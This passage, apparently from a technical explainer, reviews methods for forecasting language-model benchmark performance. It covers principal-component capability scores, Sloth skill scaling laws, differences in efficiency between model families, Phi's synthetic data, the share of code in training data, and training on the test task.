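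They first tried tasks chosen to be difficult to forecast. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had called some abilities "emergent" because small models showed almost no sign of them and larger models suddenly did well. If abilities really appear without warning, results from weak models can't be used to predict when they will appear. Other researchers suspected that the jumps came from the choice of metric, or from plotting too few models to show a gradual improvement.

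Ruan and colleagues took four such tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. The tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples.

The standard cutoff made the arithmetic tasks too easy to forecast, because many of the training models already had nearly perfect scores. For these tasks, the researchers lowered the cutoff to 2.1 × 10^22 FLOPs, a quarter of its usual value, and at most 30 of the 77 models fall within it. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate capability scores, since its word problems may require the same arithmetic. Even Llama-2 7B is above the lower cutoff, so the curve in the worked example was fitted without multiplication results from either of the Llama-2 models it predicts.

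### Results on the four tasks

The table shows the mean squared error on the stronger models, first for a curve that uses only training compute and then for curves that use one to four principal components.

| Task | Training compute | 1 component | 2 components | 3 components | 4 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.0045 | 0.0026 | 0.015 |
| Persian questions | 0.0095 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
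| Three-digit subtraction | 0.075 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.031 |

These figures include a small correction to the first version of the paper, which had an error of 0.0023 for Persian questions with three components.

Predictions from three components are typically off by 4 to 5 percentage points on the two language tasks and 11 to 13 points on arithmetic. Predictions from training compute alone are typically off by 10 to 11 points on the language tasks and 27 to 33 on arithmetic. Using three components is a large improvement, but the arithmetic predictions would still be too rough for many decisions.

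The number of parameters was a worse predictor than compute. Its predictions were typically off by about 27 points on word unscrambling, 16 on Persian questions and 72 on subtraction. For Persian questions, the fitted curve sloped downwards, so it predicted that larger models would do worse. This can happen when nearly all the models used to fit the curve score near chance, because the curve then fits noise.

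The error on Persian questions is low partly because the task is hard. The equivalent-compute formula gives Llama-2 70B a rescaled accuracy of only about 0.16. When most models in the test set score low, a forecast can't miss by much unless it predicts a jump that doesn't happen.

The fitted curves also suggest why some of these abilities looked emergent. P has to rise by about 4.4 to take accuracy from 0.10 to 0.90. On subtraction, P rises by 5.50 with each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute, so that improvement takes about six times as much compute. On multiplication, P rises by only 2.22, so it takes about 95 times as much. A family with sizes a factor of ten apart could therefore go from mostly wrong to mostly right on subtraction between one model and the next. The change is still rapid on the smooth curve, but results from weaker models in many families can help predict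 it.

Ruan and colleagues also tested three more tasks from the list of emergent abilities: two-digit addition, three-digit addition, and transliteration involving the International Phonetic Alphabet. Capability scores again predicted performance better than compute or model size did, but the stronger models did not follow the predicted trend exactly on transliteration. The researchers suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the skills this task needs. This is plausible, since a weighted sum of benchmark scores can't include an ability that none of the benchmarks measures.

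### How many components, and where to put the cutoff?

The table of errors shows that PC-1 alone is not always enough. With only that component, the method predicted word unscrambling and subtraction worse than training compute did. On subtraction, adding a second component did not change the error, and adding a third reduced it from 0.36 to 0.017.

Kearns criticises PCA as not ideal for predicting new tasks, because it chooses its components before the new task enters the analysis. For subtraction, the component that matters most for the forecast is only the third. An analyst who reasonably kept just the first two, because they explain most of the variance, would have got a very bad prediction.

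Relying on PC-3 also makes the subtraction formula sensitive to measurement error. The formula has a weight of 39.55 on PC-3, compared with 5.98 on PC-1. When it is rewritten in terms of benchmark scores, its weight on HumanEval is 20.39. If a model's HumanEval score were 0.02 too high, P would rise by 0.41, which would increase the predicted odds of a right answer by half.

Adding a fourth component gave a closer fit to the weaker models used for training on all four tasks, but worse predictions for the stronger models used for testing. On word unscrambling, the training error fell from 0.00013 to 0.00006, while the test error rose from 0.0026 to 0.015. The model overfits because the extra weight lets it fit noise in the training data.

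Three components therefore worked best on every task, but the researchers chose that number partly because it gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. Using the test models to make this choice makes the reported errors somewhat too low. Models released after the researchers had fixed their formulas provide a cleaner test.

The choice of cutoff also matters, so the team varied the share of models in the test set from 60% down to 5% and added up the error over that range. They did this twice for each of the four tasks, dividing the models once by training compute and once by accuracy on the task. Three components had a lower total error than compute or model size in seven of the eight comparisons, although they almost tied with compute on word unscrambling with the accuracy cutoff (0.0116 to 0.0118).

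The exception was Persian questions with the compute cutoff, where the total error was 0.042 with three components, 0.019 with training compute and 0.006 with PC-1 alone. Probably too few of the weaker models scored above chance to fit three separate weights reliably. For a task that almost no available model can do yet, it seems sensible to try a simpler formula as well and to distrust the forecast if the two formulas disagree.

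### What the method needs that a compute fit does not

A curve based on compute can predict a model's performance before training starts, but the multiplication formula needs seven benchmark scores from the finished model. The hold-out test excluded the stronger models' BIG-Bench results from the fit but used their standard benchmark scores to predict those results.

Part of the advantage over compute therefore comes from knowing more about each test model. The comparison is still fair for someone who has a finished model and wants to predict its score on an expensive new test. But the errors in the table are too low for someone deciding whether to train a larger model, because any error in the family's line from compute to capability scores would carry over to the prediction.

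In graphs with Llama-2-equivalent compute on the horizontal axis, each model's position on that axis comes from its benchmark scores, so the graphs are not forecasts from compute, although they look like them. Ruan and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for studying what models can do after pretraining, not to replace compute scaling laws in planning pretraining.

### From text benchmarks to vision

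A finished language model is also the usual starting point for a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. Developers connect the language model, called the backbone, to an image encoder and continue training. They want to know which backbone will work best before paying for that training. In this case the candidate backbones already exist, so their benchmark scores are available.

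*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* tests whether those scores are a good guide. A team from Meituan and Tsinghua University trained more than 150 vision-language models on 34 backbones with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, drawn from seven families. All used the same type of image encoder and the same two-stage recipe. The first stage trained only the layers connecting the encoder to the backbone, on about 5 million examples. The second trained the whole model on about 12 million examples. The backbones differ in uncontrolled ways, as in the 2024 analysis, but the training that follows is much more uniform.

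The team started with more than 200 text benchmarks and kept 40 after dropping non-English tests and merging or removing redundant ones. Three principal components explained over 95% of the variance. The team combined these components into one capability score S, choosing the weights that best predicted the results of vision-language training.

They first compared two formulas for training loss. The usual formula uses the backbone's number of parameters N and the amount of image-and-text training data D:

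loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

In this formula, E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The new formula replaces the first term:

loss = A × e^(−aS) + B/D^b + E

The exponential follows from the assumption that S increases linearly with log compute. Compute then grows exponentially with S, so a power law in compute becomes an exponential in S.

For the Falcon3 and Llama-3.2 families together, replacing parameter count with the capability score reduced the mean absolute error from 0.0383 to 0.0087. This is strong evidence that parameter count alone is a poor way to compare the two families. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B, for example, are almost the same size but had clearly different loss curves. The result is weaker evidence that the score can forecast performance, because both errors were measured on the data used to fit the formulas. The two families also include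 only six base models, and the capability score has adjustable weights that parameter count lacks.

The team then predicted accuracy, averaged over 35 image benchmarks:

accuracy = A × S + (B₀ − B₁ × S) × ln D + P₀

The first term is the backbone's own contribution. The second is the gain from image-and-text data, and stronger backbones (those with higher S) gain less from the same data. With the values fitted to base models (B₀ = 0.0160 and B₁ = 0.0078), doubling the data adds about 1.3 percentage points for a backbone with S = −0.3 and about 0.9 points for one with S = 0.3.

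Across 32 backbones, this formula had a mean absolute error of 1.29 percentage points. This is again an error of fit. The team also tested the formula on two held-out Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters each, far larger than nearly all the others. The formula predicted their accuracy over the course of training with an average error of 1.2 points, with 2.1 for the base model and 0.4 for the version trained to follow instructions.

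In another test, the team left out four of the families, one at a time. Most results were close to the predicted curves, with a few noticeable misses. The capability score extrapolated better to the 72-billion-parameter models than either a simple average of text benchmark scores or the number of parameters. These tests are stronger evidence for the capability score than the comparison on two families, although they cover only one way of connecting images to a language model.

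The prediction would be almost circular if some text benchmarks closely resembled particular image benchmarks, so the team removed every text benchmark whose rank correlation with any image benchmark was above 0.9. The fitting error barely changed, and the error on the two large Qwen models rose from 1.2 to 1.6 points. The forecast therefore seems to depend on fairly general text ability.

Individual benchmark weights are again harder to trust than the predictions. Eleven of the 40 text benchmarks had negative weights, so a higher score lowered the predicted image accuracy. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* suggests, as one explanation, that developers tune some models to the format of certain text tests. When the team refitted the formula six times with different benchmarks or model families left out, only six benchmarks had negative weights in at least five of the refits. A test of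 true-or-false logic, which had the most negative weight in the original fit, had a positive weight in four of the six refits.

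## Why do model families get different results from the same compute?

Model families get different results from the same training compute mainly because their developers use different training recipes. Developers also divide compute differently between model size and training tokens, since a small model trained on many tokens can use as much compute as a large model trained on few. An observational scaling law measures the differences in results but doesn't explain them. It fits a line relating compute to capability for each family, and the analyst has to decide how much the lines may differ.

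### How much of the line should belong to the family?

Family efficiency has two parts, the intercept (the height of the line) and the slope (the gain from more compute). For one capability score and 20 families, the analyst has three options:

| Assumption | Numbers to estimate | Tested models needed from a new family |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all families | 2 | None |
| Own intercept, shared slope | 21 | One |
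| Own intercept and own slope | 40 | Two, of different sizes |

David Owen's curves use one line for everyone. The 2024 paper lets both numbers vary by family, and Sloth lets only the intercept vary.

Ruan and colleagues found nearly straight lines within families, but straight lines can have different slopes, so this result doesn't show whether families can share a slope.

Giving each family its own slope makes extrapolation very sensitive to noise. The Yi-1.5 family has models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters. Suppose all three trained on the same number of tokens and we predict the largest model's score from the other two. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 9 to 34 billion is 3.3 times as long as the step from 6 to 9 billion. If the 6B model is on the family's true line but the 9B model scores 1 point above it, the prediction for the 34B model will be 4.3 points too high. If we already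 know the slope from other families, we only have to estimate the line's height, and averaging over the two smaller models reduces the error to 0.5 points.

Real forecasts show the same problem. In one test, Maia Polo and colleagues used the two smallest models in each family to predict the larger ones. Lines fitted to compute, with a separate intercept and slope for each family, were off by 11.1 percentage points on average over 12 benchmarks, and by 27.3 points on GSM8K. Versions of Sloth that made no distinction between families were off by only about 6 points. Single-family forecasts improve with more models, but those in the 2024 paper were unreliable even with five or more.

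A shared slope can also fit poorly, because families may improve at different rates. On BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy barely rises with size in the Pythia family but rises steeply in Qwen2. Maia Polo and colleagues link this to data, since Pythia's developers used far fewer training tokens. Extra parameters may help little when a model is trained on too little text. Pythia's flat line could also be a floor effect, though, because models scoring near chance can't show much improvement.

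### How Sloth works

Sloth (from "skills scaling laws") predicts a model's capability scores, which it calls skills, from its parameters and training tokens. For each skill,

skill = family intercept + β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(parameters) × log(tokens).

The three slopes are the same for all families, but the product term lets the value of extra parameters depend on the amount of training data. The gain from increasing log(parameters) by 1 is β₁ + β₃ log(tokens). If β₃ is positive, families trained on more text improve faster with size, as in the comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.

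If β₁ equals β₂ and β₃ is zero, the formula reduces to a line based on compute alone, because the skill then depends only on log(parameters × tokens), which is log(compute) minus a constant. Economists use the same kind of formula to study how efficiently firms turn inputs such as labour and capital into output. The family intercept corresponds to a firm's efficiency and captures whatever parameters and tokens don't, such as data quality and post-training.

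The skills then predict accuracy on each benchmark:

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(λ₁ × skill 1 + λ₂ × skill 2 + λ₃ × skill 3 + b)

The loadings λ measure how much each skill matters for the benchmark, b reflects how easy the benchmark is, and γ is the accuracy a model would get by guessing. The link function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The basic version of Sloth fixes σ as the logistic function and sets γ in advance. The full version learns a separate link for each benchmark, using a small neural network whose output can only rise with its input. A learned link can follow a benchmark whose scores level off early, as Yi-1.5's do on HellaSwag. However, Maia Polo and colleagues warn that it isn't guaranteed to extrapolate well to models very different from those in the training data.

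Sloth needs far fewer parameters because it gives each family one intercept per skill rather than one per benchmark. With 12 benchmarks and three skills, each additional family adds three intercepts instead of 12. For 50 families, Sloth has 219 parameters, excluding the weights of any learned link functions, compared with 636 for compute lines with a separate intercept for every family and benchmark.

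As with principal components, rotating the skills and loadings together leaves every prediction unchanged. For the basic version, Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the data determine the skills up to this kind of transformation. They choose a rotation that makes most loadings small and allow the skills to correlate.

The proof also requires the effects of tokens and families to be separable. If each family trained all its models on the same number of tokens, only the product term could separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of belonging to a particular family. Many families do train all their sizes on the same number of tokens, so the estimated effect of tokens deserves more caution than that of parameters.

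### How well does it predict larger models?

The data cover 30 families, or 53 if base models and their instruction-tuned versions count separately. The 12 benchmarks come from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the main test, the researchers fitted each method to the smallest member of a test family and to the other families, then predicted how the test family's larger members would perform. They excluded the test family's close relatives from the training data, such as the instruction-tuned version of a family of base models.

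The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points. The last column comes from fitting one model to both leaderboards at once, with 11 test families.

| Method | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, one line for all families | 7.8 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Compute, family intercepts | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Parameters and tokens, family intercepts, no shared skills | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
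| Three principal components predicted from compute | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Sloth, fixed link, three skills | 5.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Sloth, learned link, three skills | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the family intercept, which cuts the error from 6.1 to 4.1 points. Sloth's shared skills and learned links reduce it to 3.5, but only with three skills. The error is 4.2 with two skills and 4.1 with four, no better than the much simpler compute line with family intercepts. The basic version of Sloth does slightly worse than that line, which matters because Maia Polo and colleagues use the basic version to interpret the skills.

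The principal components predict poorly here, but Ruan and colleagues designed them for a different prediction. Maia Polo and colleagues adapted the method by predicting each component from compute and converting the results back into accuracies with a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve. They note that the resulting forecasts are often too flat and underestimate the accuracy of larger models.

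The averages hide large differences between families:

| Family | Compute, one line | Compute, family intercept | Sloth, learned link, three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 14.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| OPT | 4.2 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Falcon | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

Llama 3 is far from the common line, so a forecaster can learn a great deal about its 70B model by testing the 8B one. *Skilling laws*, an early version of the work by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, reported a similar average error of 3.5 points for larger models such as Llama 3 70B. For Falcon, knowing the smallest model's results made the forecast worse. A forecaster can estimate a family's intercept from one model but can't tell from it whether that model is typical of the family.

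Sloth predicts some benchmarks about as accurately with one intercept shared by all families as with a separate intercept for each. Its error on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 2.2 points either way, and on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA the shared intercept raised the error by only 0.4 points. A shared intercept has the advantage that it can be used to predict the scores of a family nobody has tested. But it can't replace family intercepts in general, because it gave errors of 8 to 9 points on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions).

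### Predicting Llama 3 70B's programming score

Sloth can also predict a task outside its own benchmarks for a model that doesn't exist yet. To test this, Maia Polo and colleagues left both versions of Llama 3 70B, base and instruction-tuned, out of the data and predicted their scores on HumanEval:

1. They fitted Sloth to the 12 leaderboard benchmarks.
2. They used other models' HumanEval scores to fit a logistic curve from skills to programming accuracy.
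3. They calculated the 70B models' skills from their parameters, training tokens and family intercepts.
4. They put those skills into the curve.

This is harder than the hold-out test on arithmetic and word unscrambling, because the forecaster has no benchmark results for the model being predicted. Maia Polo and colleagues call the accuracy "decent" and plot the predictions instead of reporting a numerical error. Even perfect predictions would be limited evidence, since both test models are the same size and come from closely related families.

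The weights in the curve are 1.35 for reasoning, 0.22 for instruction following and −0.02 for knowledge. Skills are measured in standard deviations, so a model one standard deviation better at reasoning has nearly four times the odds of solving a programming problem.

The researchers also compared Sloth with the 2024 method in the setting that method was built for, where the 70B models' leaderboard scores are known. The two had similar errors, so Sloth's advantage is that it doesn't need those scores.

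### What do the skills measure?

Maia Polo and colleagues named the three skills after looking at their loadings:

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.43 | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| MATH | 3.42 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| MMLU | 1.71 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.65 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Winogrande | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| HellaSwag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
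| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| IFEval | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

"Common sense" would probably be a more accurate name for the second skill than "knowledge". HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense, depend on it about as much as they depend on reasoning, while MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly depends on it.

In this analysis, reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters and only slightly on training tokens. Knowledge rises strongly with both. Instruction following also rises with both, but instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to do as users ask, changes it far more than scale does. The paper is inconsistent about how instruction tuning affects reasoning. According to the text there is no clear rule, but according to the caption of the relevant graph the effect is moderately negative.

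The findings on reasoning and knowledge stay much the same whether the analysis uses two, three or four skills. The findings on instruction following change more. With two skills, instruction following merges with the others and the benefit of instruction tuning is no longer visible. With four, the benefit is visible again, but instruction following no longer appears to depend on both parameters and tokens. Because the analyst chooses the number of skills, the conclusion about how scale affects instruction following is weak.

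### Adding margins of error

Sloth predicts a single score without indicating how far off it might be. In December 2025, Cai and colleagues published a latent variable framework that keeps Sloth's formula for skills but turns it into a full statistical model.

Sloth estimates each family's intercept freely. The main change in the new framework is to assume that the intercepts follow a normal distribution across families. Each estimate then combines the family's own results with what is typical of other families. If only one member of a family has been tested, the estimate stays closer to the average, so an atypical model distorts it less.

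Benchmark scores also vary randomly around their expected value μ. They follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with variance

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ).

Each benchmark has its own φ, and a larger value means that scores stay closer to the prediction.

Cai and colleagues tie each skill to one benchmark, so the skills can't be replaced by mixtures of one another that fit the data equally well. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family has only a few models. The errors also become approximately normal, so they can calculate standard errors for the slopes. These results assume that the statistical model is correct, so they can't show whether the slopes are the same in every family.

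To compute a 95% prediction interval, a computer repeatedly draws plausible values for the slopes and loadings, then a plausible intercept given the family's tested members, and finally a random score. The interval covers the middle 95% of those scores.

The data include 285 models from 170 families, with fine-tuned models counted as separate families. A standard criterion for balancing fit against complexity improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four, so the researchers used four. The test covered models such as Qwen2 72B, Llama 3 70B and Yi-1.5 34B, each with smaller models from the same family in the training data. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. This is encouraging, but about ten test models from a handful of families are too few to establish that the intervals are right 95% of the time.

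Most intervals were narrow, except those for GPQA and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories), where scores don't rise cleanly with model size. Most of the width comes from random variation in scores, and much less from uncertainty about the slopes, so collecting more models would not narrow the intervals much.

### How large are the differences between families?

The framework sets the standard deviation of family intercepts to 1 for every skill, so we can compare the effect of belonging to a better family with the effect of scale. The table applies the published slopes to a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, where the product term is zero.

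| Skill (benchmark that defines it) | Gain from doubling parameters | Gain from doubling tokens | Increase in parameters that matches a family one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 10 times |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 190 times |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.58 | 0.27 | 3.3 times |
| Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 4.6 times |

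A model family has a different efficiency for each skill. In mathematics, a model from a family one standard deviation above average in efficiency matches a model with ten times as many parameters from an average family. In common sense, the same advantage is equivalent to only 3.3 times as many parameters. Efficiencies are correlated across skills, at above 0.5 between logic and mathematics and between logic and common sense, but a family can still be good at one skill and ordinary at another. For instance, Yi-1.5's chat models are clearly better than its base models at following instructions and nearly the same at everything else.

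Cai and colleagues conclude that each skill scales in its own way, and that instruction following depends only weakly on parameters and data. The dependence is weak for the small model in the table but not for larger ones. Instruction following has a product term of 0.154, more than four standard errors from zero. At 70 billion parameters, this term raises the gain from doubling tokens from 0.22 to 0.68, slightly more than the gain in mathematics. At 15 trillion tokens, a family one standard deviation above average is equivalent to having about five times as many parameters, rather than 190 times as many.

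### Parameters or tokens?

Both papers use their slopes to calculate how best to use a fixed amount of compute for each skill, and their answers differ greatly. The table compares their closest budgets, 1.9 × 10^23 FLOPs for Sloth and 2.5 × 10^23 for the latent variable framework.

| Goal | Sloth | Latent variable framework |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in Sloth, reasoning) | 72 billion parameters, 0.45 trillion tokens | 2.8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
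| Common sense (in Sloth, knowledge) | 2.2 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 180 billion parameters, 0.24 trillion tokens |
| Instruction following | 2.2 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.2 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |

Sloth's recommendation for mathematics is a large model trained on little data, while the latent variable framework's is a small model trained on a lot. For common sense, the recommendations are reversed. The disagreement about common sense is partly due to different definitions, because HellaSwag defines the skill in the latent variable framework, while in Sloth, HellaSwag scores depend on both reasoning and knowledge. Definitions don't explain the disagreement about mathematics, since GSM8K and MATH have by far the largest loadings on Sloth's reasoning skill.

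The likely cause is how the two methods treat families. Because Sloth estimates each family's intercept freely, its estimate of the effect of tokens comes mostly from families whose members trained on different amounts of data. The later framework also uses comparisons between families, and it relies on them heavily because it has fewer than two models per family on average. Those comparisons are fair only if a family's efficiency is unrelated to how much data its developers used. Newer families tend to have more tokens and better recipes, including more mathematical text, so the framework may attribute gains from better recipes to the additional tokens.

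Cai and colleagues point out that a 2025 study by Nicholas Roberts and others supports their version, finding that knowledge questions benefit more from parameters and reasoning more from data. Still, neither set of recommendations looks safe for planning a training run, because most of them lie at the edge of the permitted range. A formula that is nearly linear in the logarithms almost always has its optimum at an extreme. For a budget of 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, the later framework's recommendation for mathematics is a model with 70 million parameters trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, which is unlike anything developers build.

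### A new family needs a tested member

Maia Polo and colleagues say the main limitation of Sloth's predictions is that they require data from at least one model in the family. The latent variable framework can in principle cover an untested family by drawing its intercept from the distribution across all families, but that distribution is very wide. In mathematics, its middle 95% spans a range equivalent to a several-thousand-fold difference in parameter count for a model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

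Testing one small model removes much of this uncertainty, as long as the model scores above chance. A chance-level score on a benchmark gives almost no information about the family's intercept, so the forecaster has to infer it from easier benchmarks that depend on the same skill.

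## Which training choices make a family depart from the common trend?

Apart from scale, training data seems to matter most. The clearest example is Phi, a family of small models that Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text. When Ruan and colleagues plotted PC-1 against training compute, most models followed one pattern, but Phi was a clear outlier.

### How unusual is Phi?

In the earlier multiplication example, Phi-2's Llama-2-equivalent compute was 2.7 × 10^23 FLOPs, about 12 times its actual compute. For the smaller Phi-1.5, the same formula gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 46 times the actual 1.2 × 10^21.

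These ratios come mostly from Phi's scores on one benchmark, the programming test HumanEval. Phi-2's P is 2.31 higher than that of Pythia-12B, which used about the same compute. Phi-2's lead on HumanEval adds 2.46, its leads on MMLU and ARC-C add another 0.91, and its weak score on the multilingual test XWinograd subtracts 1.06. If Phi-2 had scored 0.39 on HumanEval instead of 0.49, its ratio would be 6 instead of 12.

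On other tasks the gap can be much smaller or larger. Phi-2's ratio is under 4 for three-digit subtraction but about 50 for BIG-Bench Hard when models answer without written reasoning.

Ruan and colleagues think Phi probably looks so efficient because the usual estimate leaves out the compute used to generate its training text. A rough calculation can check whether the missing amount is plausible. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, so if the generating model had 175 billion parameters, as GPT-3 did, each token would take 3.5 × 10^11 FLOPs. Closing Phi-2's gap on multiplication would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 0.7 trillion generated tokens, which is half the number Phi-2 trained on. Closing the gap for Phi-1.5 would take 0.15 trillion generated tokens, which equals the total number it trained on.

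The compute used to generate training text could therefore account for much of the gap on multiplication, but only if the generating model was that large and Phi's developers rarely repeated the text. It is a weaker explanation for GSM8K, the test of mathematical word problems, where the gap is 5.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. Using that much compute would mean generating more tokens than Phi-2 trained on.

Counting all the compute used to generate synthetic text wouldn't explain why the text helps, since a developer could spend the same compute generating useless text. More plausibly, the text helps by passing on some of what a larger model has learned. In that case, the smaller model's compute figure also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, although that compute can be spread across many smaller models.

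### What does training on code change?

The table shows the results of applying two of the published formulas to Phi and three families that specialise in code. Each figure in the last two columns is a model's Llama-2-equivalent compute divided by its actual compute, so a model with a value of 1 is as efficient as Llama-2.

| Model | Actual compute (10^22 FLOPs) | Ratio on two-digit multiplication | Ratio on GSM8K without written reasoning |
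|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.12 | 46 | 103 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 | 12 | 27 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 10.6 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51 | 2.4 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 9.3 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

The code models are much closer to the common trend than Phi, and three of the four fall above or below it depending on the task. The GSM8K ratios are also more extreme because P rises by only 1.09 with each tenfold increase in compute, so a modest difference in P becomes a large difference in equivalent compute. The figure of 103 for Phi-1.5 is best read as very high rather than as a precise estimate.

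StarCoderBase and CodeLlama-7B have nearly the same HumanEval score (0.34) and used similar amounts of compute, but their ratios on multiplication are 0.55 and 1.5. Most of the difference in these ratios comes from XWinograd, where StarCoderBase scores 0.60 and CodeLlama scores 0.73. CodeLlama began as a general language model and kept some of its general language ability.

CodeLlama is especially informative because its developers started from Llama-2 and continued training, mainly on code. We can therefore compare the same model before and after:

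| Benchmark | Llama-2 7B | CodeLlama-7B | Llama-2 70B | CodeLlama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ARC-C | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| HellaSwag | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Programming improved greatly at both sizes, while knowledge and common sense got worse despite the extra compute. This is better evidence about the effect of training on code than a comparison between unrelated families, because the models share a starting point. However, there is no control model that continued training on ordinary text for equally long, so the way the extra training was done could have caused some of the losses.

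### Which recorded features improve predictions?

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, looked for such effects across 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded architectural details, such as the number of layers and the type of positional encoding (how a model keeps track of word order). They also recorded the number of training tokens and how much of the training data was English, web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text.

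Many developers don't publish their data mixture, so the team also estimated it from the models' output. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 documents from each model, prompting it with only the start-of-text marker, and used another language model to sort the documents by type. Where the true mixture was known, the estimated share of web text had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share.

They then predicted each benchmark score with decision trees, which can handle features such as "type of normalisation" that don't fit a simple formula. The table shows the average error in percentage points for some benchmarks. The baseline always predicts the median score of the models in the training set.

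| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and tokens | All selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Adding features beyond model size and training tokens reduced the error on every benchmark, by between 3% (on the mathematics test MathQA) and 28% (on Lambada). In percentage points, the gains are mostly small. On MMLU, size and tokens remove about 8 points of error, and the extra features remove less than half a point.

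The gains may also be somewhat too high because Liu and colleagues picked features by how much they reduced the error on these same models. Their very small p-values come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds, which shows that the gains don't depend on a lucky split of the data, but not that they would hold for other models. A feature can also help just by revealing which family a model belongs to, if the predictor was trained on other models from that family.

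The share of code in the training data was one of the most important features. More code went with better HumanEval scores and worse scores on ARC-C, HellaSwag, Winogrande and Lambada, the same trade-off as in CodeLlama. A share of 15–25% seemed to balance these gains and losses. Models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural choices unrelated to size had only minor effects, although all the models in the sample were dense transformers.

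Liu and colleagues checked two of the findings by training models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results largely agreed with the finding about code. Around 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was best for language and programming together. The evidence on web text was mixed, because one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Each run used 10 billion tokens and about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly 1/3,000 of the compute for Llama-2 7B. The best share of code could well be different for a large model.

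In the free-running texts, Phi and SmolLM, another family trained on synthetic data, produced unusually many question words, which suggests that their training data included a lot of questions and answers. Some of Phi's apparent efficiency may therefore come from training on tasks like those in benchmarks.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this kind of practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It is like preparing for an exam by working through many similar ones, whereas contamination, in which benchmark questions or answers leak into the training data, is like seeing the exam paper beforehand.

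Developers can train on test-like text openly and for good reasons. Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by testing which raised benchmark scores, and this can favour test-like text even if no one adds it deliberately.

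The study compared 56 base models trained before or after November 2023, roughly when technical reports began to mention such practices. It fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N,

where r is the accuracy from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

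Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some of them rose tens of points from chance level. The remaining difference between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant.

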